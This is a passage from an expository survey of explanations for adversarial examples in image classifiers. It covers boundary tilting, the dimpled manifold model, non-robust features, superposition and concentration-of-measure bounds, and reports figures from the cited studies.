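Training against several norms at once helps, but accuracy is still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them for each image. Union accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The method reached 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9 for the better of two earlier methods, and 39.7 per cent on 100 ImageNet classes, compared with 37.5.

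Some robustness goals may also conflict. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a CIFAR-10 network that was already robust in ℓ∞ and measured how training it against one type of attack affected its robustness to others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change an image's content or appearance more broadly, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones.

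Another approach replaces the norm with a measure closer to human vision. *DASH* (2025) combines existing norm-limited attacks and constrains the result with perceptual measures such as LPIPS, which compares a trained network's responses to two images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) shows how far the two kinds of measure can differ. An ℓ1 attack can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. For one ImageNet attack, capping the change to each pixel value at 4/255 lowered the median LPIPS distance by about 68 per cent. The paper cautions that a lower LPIPS distance doesn't mean that people can't see the change.

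Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect perceptual distance is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. They define it as a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could label a new image correctly by comparing it with one example of each class. Their ImageNet examples show how far ℓ2 is from this ideal. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A network whose prediction stays the same under every change of that size will still label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the boundary is close enough to separate the two images, harmless changes may also alter the prediction.

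## Why the boundary passes so close: data manifolds and features

The boundary that separates goldfinches from pineapples also passes close to individual images, in directions where a person would notice no change. Researchers explain this in two main ways. Manifold accounts start from the observation that natural images fill very little of the input space, so the training data hardly constrain the boundary in most directions. Feature accounts hold that networks learn to use small, barely visible patterns that predict the label.

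Most researchers expect natural images to lie on or near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. A change to an image is on-manifold if it moves the image along this surface and off-manifold if it moves the image perpendicular to it. Nobody knows the manifold's exact shape, but a flat approximation shows how few dimensions it might need. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 98 directions out of 3,072 account for 90 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 216 account for 95 per cent.

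### Boundary tilting

A boundary can separate the classes perfectly and still pass very close to the data. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, one class is at (1, 0), the other is at (−1, 0), and x₂ is zero for every natural input. The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the classes with an ℓ2 margin of 1. Tilting the line by 81 degrees gives 0.156x₁ + 0.988x₂ = 0. Every natural input keeps its label, because x₂ is zero and only the sign of x₁ matters. But the margin falls to 0.156, and the boundary point nearest to (1, 0) is now (0.976, −0.155). An attacker can reach it with little change to x₁, mostly by changing x₂, which never varies in the data.

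Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed this mechanism in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and showed that it also works when the data are not perfectly flat. If the data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of inputs, but it shrinks the distance to the boundary about sixfold for an input with x₂ near zero. Tanay and Griffin measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes.

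Tanay and Griffin argued against Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to linear behaviour in many dimensions. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the classifier on 99 per cent of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the ℓ2 norm of the images, and was equally visible at both sizes. They also built a task in which half of each image is noise and the other half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noisy half, so an attacker could change its answer only by turning black into white. Linearity alone therefore doesn't produce adversarial examples, and the direction of the weights matters.

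Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilting of a boundary during training to overfitting. They found that weak regularisation (a small penalty on large weights) let support vector machines use low-variance directions to fit individual training images. They distinguish this from tilting that improves accuracy, which can happen when a low-variance direction carries real information about the label.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* proposes nearly the opposite failure, in which the high-variance directions cannot separate the classes, and the low-variance ones contain subtle features that a robust classifier needs but gradient descent learns too slowly. In a linear model with a squared loss, for example, the error in a weight shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of its input. With a step size of 0.5, the error halves in one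 step if the variance is 1, but takes about 1.4 million steps to halve if the variance is one millionth.

### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the manifold account to the curved boundaries of deep networks. They call the usual two-dimensional drawing "highly misleading". In such drawings, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, the data spread over the whole plane. No direction leads away from all natural images, so the only way to reach the boundary is to move towards images of the other class.

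Shamir and colleagues trained a network on red and blue clusters arranged in a chessboard pattern on a horizontal sheet, halfway up a three-dimensional cube. The trained boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below the red clusters and rising slightly above the blue ones, instead of forming the vertical walls between clusters that we might expect. The shortest way across it from any data point is therefore a small step up or down.

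In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the clinging phase, which is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the manifold. If the boundary starts well above a region that contains both classes, one class is already on the correct side and has little effect, while the other pulls the boundary down. If it starts below the region, the classes switch roles and the boundary moves up. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends around the training images to put each one on its correct side.

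Steep scores make the second phase easier. Suppose a network needs a lead of 5 for the correct class at every image. If the score changes by 10 per unit of height, the boundary has to be 0.5 away from each image, above some and below others. If it changes by 100 per unit, dimples of 0.05 are enough, and the boundary can bend gently between neighbouring images of different classes. However, an attacker then also has to move an image only 0.05 to cross the boundary.

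The three-dimensional experiment shows the boundary directly, but its data are much simpler than photographs. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance from test images to the boundary of a 50-layer network fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. Mickisch and colleagues also saw an early fall, but only after the margin jumped during the first epoch. The distances were already small before training, so clinging cannot be the only reason for small margins in high dimensions.

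Under this model, if adversarial training moves each training image a distance 2ε off the manifold and keeps its correct label, the dimples have to become about 2ε deeper, but the overall shape of the boundary stays much the same. Once the dimples are deep enough, the gradient has a larger component along the manifold. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why changes that fool robust networks often resemble the target class.

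*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures instead that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions. This would also move adversarial examples closer to the manifold, so observing that movement alone doesn't show which conjecture is right.

### Perturbations on and off the manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstruct it. Slightly changing these numbers alters the reconstructed image, and these alterations give the directions along the estimated manifold. They then measured how much of each ℓ2 PGD perturbation lay in those directions, and ran a second attack that could change the image only along them.

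Most of a random change is also off-manifold. For a k-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space, the whole change is about √(n/k) times as long as its part along the manifold, the same factor as for Fawzi and colleagues' random subspaces. The table compares this ratio for random and PGD changes. The last column gives the average distance an on-manifold attack needed, divided by the distance an unrestricted attack needed.

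| Images | Manifold dimensions | Length ÷ on-manifold part, random change | Length ÷ on-manifold part, PGD change | Distance for on-manifold attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

On-manifold attacks needed much larger changes than unrestricted attacks, while attacks confined to off-manifold directions needed changes only 1 to 3 per cent larger. Shamir and colleagues take this as support for their model. But PGD changes were more off-manifold than random changes only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, they were aligned with the manifold more than random changes were.

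The other figures add little independent evidence. If the boundary is nearly flat, the last column should match the fourth, and it nearly does. Shamir and colleagues also report that the on-manifold part of a change produced only 8, 4 and 2 per cent of its effect on the scores. For a change that follows the gradient of a linear function, this share would be the square of the fraction of the change's length that lies on the manifold, or about 7, 3 and 3 per cent. The measurements show that off-manifold directions are enough for an attack, but not that networks are especially sensitive to them.

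The estimate of the manifold is also rough. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder was trained on only two classes, planes and cars, and its reconstructions were on average 7.9 away from the original images in ℓ2, about 26 times the average distance to an adversarial example. The "on-manifold" directions therefore belong to a surface some distance from the image, and the directions of the manifold at the image itself could be different.

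How the changes look is better evidence that on-manifold and off-manifold directions differ. In a change from 8 to 2, the on-manifold part darkened segments of the digit, which opened its loops. In a change from plane to ship, it coloured the grass blue. The off-manifold part looked like noise. On ImageNet, however, the on-manifold changes were too small to see.

### A theorem for data on a flat subspace

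Melamed and colleagues prove that off-manifold vulnerability occurs in a simplified setting. The data lie exactly on a linear subspace, and the network has two layers, only the first of which is trained. Each update to a hidden unit's weights is a weighted sum of training images, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value.

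These leftover weights make the score sensitive to changes that the training data never contain. Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number perpendicular to the data, m the number of hidden units and k the number active at a given input. With high probability, the perpendicular part of the score's gradient has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and 90 per cent of the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, this value is 0.47. Under stronger conditions, a perturbation that is small compared with typical inputs flips the label, and the same direction works for many inputs.

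The theorem supports only part of the dimpled manifold model. In Shamir and colleagues' account, training builds up the steep perpendicular gradients because they are useful, whereas in the theorem they are a by-product of initialisation. The result on flipped labels also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), which limits the network to eight hidden units when the input has 3,072 dimensions. Real images vary at least a little in most directions, so training would change the perpendicular weights too.

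The mechanism suggests two remedies, and Melamed and colleagues show that both work in their setting. Starting with smaller random weights means that the part of the weights perpendicular to the data is smaller after training. An ℓ2 penalty on the weights shrinks that part at every step, and the data produce no gradient to counteract the shrinking.

Direct objections to the dimpled manifold model are harder to find. The presenter of an explanatory video with the same title as the paper, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, disagrees with the paper and sketches a rival "Stretchy Feature Model", but offers this as personal opinion. Shamir and colleagues name transfer between networks as the main problem they leave open.

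### Useful patterns that people do not see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the directions in which the boundary is close are informative. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. A network can still lower its standard training loss by using such a feature, because the loss depends only on the feature's correlation with the label.

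Low-variance directions can be such features. Suppose the two classes have averages (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate, x₁, and 0.01 in the second, x₂. The sign of x₁ gives the right class 84 per cent of the time. The sign of x₂ is almost never wrong, because its average is ten standard deviations from zero, but changing x₂ by 0.2 reverses it. The most accurate linear classifier gives x₂ a thousand times as much weight as x₁. This weighting is, in Tanay and Griffin's terms, a tilt that improves accuracy, and it leaves a typical margin of only about 0.1.

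Ilyas and colleagues analyse robust training for normal distributions of this kind. It acts as if the data varied more than they do in every direction, replacing each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's allowance grows. With λ = 4, the weight on x₂ in the example drops from a thousand times the weight on x₁ to about 0.6 times.

They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by removing non-robust features from the training images. For each image, they adjusted an unrelated picture until it produced similar activations to the original in a robust network's last hidden layer. Standard training on the adjusted pictures gave a network with good accuracy and substantial robustness on ordinary test images. When they used a standard network instead of the robust one to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method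 was the same, so the difference must come from the data.

### Training on apparently mislabelled images

Their best-known experiment asks whether adversarial changes alone contain enough information to learn from.

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, and change the image slightly so that this network assigns it to the target class.
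3. Relabel the changed image with the target class. A picture of a dog that the network now takes for a cat gets the label "cat", though it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network from scratch on only these images, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. In the "random" version, the researchers drew each target class at random, so it occasionally matches the original label. In the "fixed" version, each class maps to one other class, so all dogs might be labeled "horse".

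| Training data | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

To a person, almost every training label looks wrong. The fixed version is the harder test because each kind of visible object always appears with the same wrong label. A network that learned only from visible objects would call every test dog a horse and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7 per cent on ten classes, so it learned something else from the changes that also applies to unattacked images.

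With random targets, some of the accuracy comes from visible patterns. These start out unrelated to the new labels, but they become predictive if the attack strengthens them even slightly towards the target. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5 per cent after training on the random version and 6.8 per cent, which is below chance, after training on the fixed one. The fixed version therefore gives much cleaner evidence for non-robust features.

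Another objection is that the new network just copies the first one, a process called distillation, since the first network chose the changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment works across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is their own hypothesis, and the copied features would help on ordinary test images only if they predicted the correct labels there.

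Ilyas and colleagues also use the experiment to explain transfer. They trained five architectures on the fixed version made with a 50-layer ResNet. The ResNet's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this version, as we would expect if those architectures pick up non-robust features similar to the ResNet's.

### What the manifold accounts predict

If tilting were the whole explanation, the experiment should fail. In the first two-dimensional example, x₂ carries no information. An attack that moves each point to the same distance on the other side of the tilted boundary takes (1, 0) to (0.95, −0.31) and (−1, 0) to (−0.95, 0.31). Each moved point then gets the other's label. A maximum-margin linear classifier trained on these two relabeled points misclassifies both original points.

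The experiment succeeds in the example where x₂ is informative. The attack moves the average of x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 in one class and from −0.1 to 0.1 in the other, and relabelling restores the correct relation between x₂ and the label. The new classifier gives x₁ a weight of the wrong sign, but x₂ outweighs it, so ordinary inputs get the right label. The CIFAR-10 result therefore counts against tilting along uninformative directions, at least as a full explanation.

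Shamir and colleagues interpret this geometrically. In a simplified example, the manifold is at height 0, and the first network classifies anything above its boundary as a cat and anything below it as guacamole. Its boundary is at −1 near the cat images and +1 near the guacamole images. The attack moves cats down to −2, with the label "guacamole", and guacamole up to +2, with the label "cat". When a new network is trained on these shifted images, its boundary first moves close to them, then bends to put each on the side its label requires. If it ends up one unit away from them, it is at −1 near the cats and +1 near the guacamole, where the first network's boundary was. Ordinary cat images, at height 0, are above it, so the new network classifies them as cats.

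This works only if the new boundary stops between the shifted images and the originals. It could instead rise to +1 over the cats, which would also give the shifted cats their assigned label but would mislabel every ordinary cat. Training must therefore favor the nearer position, perhaps because it tends to produce steep vertical gradients. The explanation also assumes that the two networks use the same "vertical" direction, which isn't guaranteed when thousands of directions are perpendicular to the manifold.

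### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that fool one network and no others. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the attacked one, from different random starts. His attack lowers the sum of two losses, one for the target class on the attacked network and one for the correct class averaged over the other ten, so the result has to exploit some peculiarity of the attacked network.

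On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, ordinary PGD pushed 99.6 per cent of images into the target class, and 52.1 per cent fooled a newly trained network in the same way. Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time on the first network and 0.8 per cent of the time on a new one. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. The table shows how often the new network gave ordinary test images their correct label, and how often it gave them the shifted label a person would have learned from the training set.

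| Attack used to make the training set | Correct label (%) | Shifted label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

With Nakkiran's examples, the new network learned from the visible objects and ignored the changes. So a boundary can be close to images in directions unrelated to the label. Even with ordinary PGD in ℓ∞, the visible objects influenced the network more than the hidden patterns did.

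The result is also awkward for the dimpled manifold account. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as a useful component along the manifold plus a random component perpendicular to it, and he designed his attack to follow only the random one. He did not measure these components. If his picture is right, a network learns nothing from off-manifold changes, whereas Shamir and colleagues attribute everything it learns to them. Their model could accommodate the result if each network has some perpendicular directions of its own and shares others with other networks, but this again raises the question of why adversarial examples transfer, which the model leaves open.

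Nakkiran also shows that vulnerability can arise without any fragile pattern in the data. His images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9 on the scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained an 18-layer network on 10,000 such images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then altered its predictions on almost every test image. The network was robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

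Engstrom and colleagues accept these results and say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing errors such as overfitting won't remove the ones that do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the examples that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs".

### Features that share directions

Researchers have recently looked for the cause inside the network. A hidden layer with n units has only n perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than n features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works well when few features are active at once. However, it also causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

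In a small example, a network has four classes and a two-dimensional hidden layer. The input gives the evidence for each class, and the correct class has the most. The network assigns the classes the directions right, up, left and down, so evidence for the third class cancels evidence for the first, and evidence for the fourth cancels evidence for the second. With evidence of (1, 0.7, 0, 0.2), the first class scores 1 − 0 = 1 and the second scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. An attack that changes each number by 0.13 can produce (0.87, 0.83, 0.13, 0.07). The first class still has the most evidence, but it scores 0.74 and the second scores 0.76. Half of the attack's effect came from changing the evidence for the third and fourth classes, which should not affect the choice between the first two. With four hidden dimensions, the network could keep the evidence for each class separate and would still answer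 correctly.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on tasks of this kind. They calculated the most damaging change from the overlaps, and PGD found nearly the same one, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. They then intervened on the network in several ways:

- When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded without changing the true class.
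- With the hidden layer's size fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as they added classes.
- When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone.

These tests show that superposition can cause vulnerability. The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because a linear network can compute the true rule exactly only if it has enough dimensions, so removing superposition also removed the network's main source of error.

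A further experiment measured how often attacks transfer between networks trained from different random starts. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur together in a fixed circular pattern, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98 per cent transferred. Correlations in the data can therefore give separate networks shared weaknesses, which the dimpled manifold model does not explain.

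The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The networks with two dimensions were only 59 per cent accurate. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more than ten dimensions in their last hidden layer and are still easy to fool, so overlap between the class directions can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. Overlaps in earlier layers might be, but these experiments don't test them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

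Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a stronger case that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both, and the robust network they examined had half the average interference of the standard one.

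Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a proxy for it in 18-layer ImageNet networks. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, and its error was lower for more robust networks. They can't think of a reason for this other than less superposition, but robust training would also leave fewer features to rebuild if it simply discards non-robust ones, as Ilyas and colleagues propose. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers.

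They interpret the relabelling experiment as evidence that an adversarial change activates a mixture of useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network can learn those features from it. This explanation fits the results for PGD. If it is right, Nakkiran's attack might exploit overlaps specific to one network. Neither paper tests the explanation by repeating the experiment with a controlled amount of superposition.

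### Where the accounts conflict

Shamir and colleagues regard their model and that of Ilyas and colleagues as complementary, and suggest that off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features. That can't be true if off-manifold means that natural images don't vary in that direction at all, because a quantity that is the same in every image can't help predict the label. The two accounts are compatible only if natural images vary slightly in the relevant directions, as in the example where x₂ was informative. This is possible for CIFAR-10, where the 2,974 directions beyond the first 98 still account for 10 per cent of the variance.

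Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the boundary closest at low frequencies on MNIST and ImageNet. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so low variance doesn't fully explain why the boundary is close either.

The accounts also differ about what adversarial training changes. Shamir and colleagues expect it to deepen the dimples in the boundary but otherwise leave the boundary much the same. Deeper dimples should make the boundary turn more sharply, which they give as a reason for lower accuracy. Paiton and colleagues measured a flatter boundary, which fits the removal of tilt better, unless their sample missed the sharp turns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the network stops relying on some features altogether.

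Tanay and Griffin expect a stronger weight penalty to make a network more robust, as do Melamed and colleagues, because it shrinks weights along directions in which the data hardly vary. Stevinson and colleagues warn that it can make a network less robust. In their vision transformers without a narrow layer, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the effective number of dimensions in the last layer from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They did not report whether these networks became easier to fool, which would distinguish the two predictions.

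Several of these causes can operate in the same network. As Stevinson and colleagues note, an attack finds whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Removing one cause therefore increases an image's margin only up to the distance of the next-nearest weakness.

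## High dimension and the size of class regions

The manifold and feature accounts depend on what a network learns. Another argument depends only on the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, whatever the shape of its boundary. In many dimensions, a small set of errors can be close to almost every input, an effect called concentration of measure.

### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, study an artificial task. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A spherical boundary of radius 1.15 around that centre would separate the two classes without error.

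They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so the true label can't change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

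The spheres are the data manifold here, so an adversarial example doesn't have to leave the manifold.

A simpler network shows how errors can be both this rare and this close. It squares its hidden values and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. It makes no errors exactly when every coefficient α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, the network had 325 of its 500 coefficients outside this range, but its estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

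The errors in the coefficients cancel out on typical points. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.5. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so the sum is about 0.85 and the label is right. An error requires more than 71 per cent of the squared length to be in the first group, which happens for fewer than one random point in a trillion. But an attacker can cause an error by moving a typical point only 0.22.

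With unlimited new data, the same network learned all 500 coefficients correctly. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution. Further training lowered the average loss but created adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

### Error rate and distance

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a bound for any classifier on this task. Suppose it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere. To keep the errors as far as possible from the other points, one would gather them into a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so nearly all points are close to the equator, and so is the edge of the cap. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

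−Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate below two in a million.

They compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit, both for the simple quadratic network and for an eight-layer network with 29 million weights. These networks were therefore nearly as robust as their error rates allowed.

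The limit disappears if the error rate is zero. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres from the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. Linking points that are closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated, and a small change to a point doesn't alter this.

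### Bounds for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for the cube of valid images, in which every pixel value is between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to some class. Let U be the highest density of that class's images, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the cube. Then the share of these images that the classifier either mislabels or can be made to mislabel by an ℓ2 change of at most ε is at least

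1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the share is 99.97 per cent. The theorem covers any change of label, including cases where the true label also changes.

Natural images are far from evenly spread, and the guarantee weakens quickly as U grows. Suppose a class evenly fills a box half as wide as the cube in every direction. For images of CIFAR-10 size, U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. That is a large distance, since two images of random noise are typically only 22.6 apart. If the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to every pixel thickens the surface, but U would still be enormous.

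They also show that adding pixels doesn't by itself make images harder to classify robustly. If we replace each MNIST pixel with a 2-by-2 block of identical pixels, the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, and so does the image's ℓ2 norm. Their adversarially trained networks followed this rule, while networks with standard training became easier to fool as the images grew. MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U.

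Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a generator turns d random normal numbers into an image, and that changing these numbers by some distance changes the image by at most L times that distance. For any classifier, if no class makes up more than half of the images, at least 83 per cent of the images are within 2L of an image with a different label. If the images are scaled so that their typical length is √d, this distance is small relative to that length when d is large and L is not.

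They estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using an image generator with d = 100. At least a quarter of the generated images must have an adversarial example within 10 per cent of the typical image length. The measured distance for the closest quarter was 0.02 per cent for a standard network and 0.2 per cent for a PGD-trained one. The theorem would therefore allow the standard network's boundary to be 500 times as far away, so it can't explain why that boundary is so close.

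The assumption of a smooth generator may also be wrong. The theorem applies to human vision too, so if people are hard to fool with small changes, no smooth generator with very many inputs can describe natural images. A generator that uses a separate function for each class avoids this problem because its output can jump between classes. The 2020 paper *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* extends the bounds to such generators.

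These proofs use isoperimetric inequalities, which give the smallest possible size of the neighbourhood around a set of a given size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth. This fits Mickisch and colleagues' finding that the decision boundary passes very close to images before training. The proof does not directly apply to trained networks, because their weights are not random.

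### How concentrated real images are

The sphere is equally wide in every direction, but MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues made a flat cut across the direction of greatest variation so that 1 per cent of the digits lay beyond it. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the region beyond the cut was 6.59. For a standard network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. An error rate of about 1 per cent therefore doesn't force errors to be as close as they are on MNIST. Zhao also thinks the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

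Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this test into a general method. They search for a set that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If a classifier's errors formed exactly this set, its robust accuracy would be the share of images outside the set and its neighbourhood. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the search by using half spaces, which are regions bounded by a flat cut. The last two columns of the table include the errors themselves.

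| Images | ε in ℓ∞ | Share of errors required (%) | Share within ε, 2019 method (%) | Share within ε, 2021 method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5 | 17.5 | 8.0 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5 | 18.1 | 6.3 |

On CIFAR-10, a classifier that is wrong on 5 per cent of images could have a robust accuracy of about 93.7 per cent. The most robust network on RobustBench has a similar error rate, but its robust accuracy is only 75.3 per cent. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of vulnerability on these datasets.

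The calculation doesn't show that anyone could train such a classifier, which would have to label every input outside the chosen set correctly. Its errors would also be strange, since a flat cut might put all the brightest images in the chosen set, however easy they are to recognise. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a useful limit must account for the labels.

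### Errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply the same geometry to noisy copies of a single image. Suppose the image is at ℓ2 distance d from a flat boundary, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the label. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are, so the noise crosses the boundary with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Rearranging gives

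d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a network mislabels 1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. The noise is typically 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, long, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions, the noise would be about 0.17 long.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used PGD to estimate the distance to the boundary. Most images were close to the predicted line, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its boundary was farther away than the formula predicts. The attack stopped at a distance of 1, so the experiment didn't test the relation beyond that.

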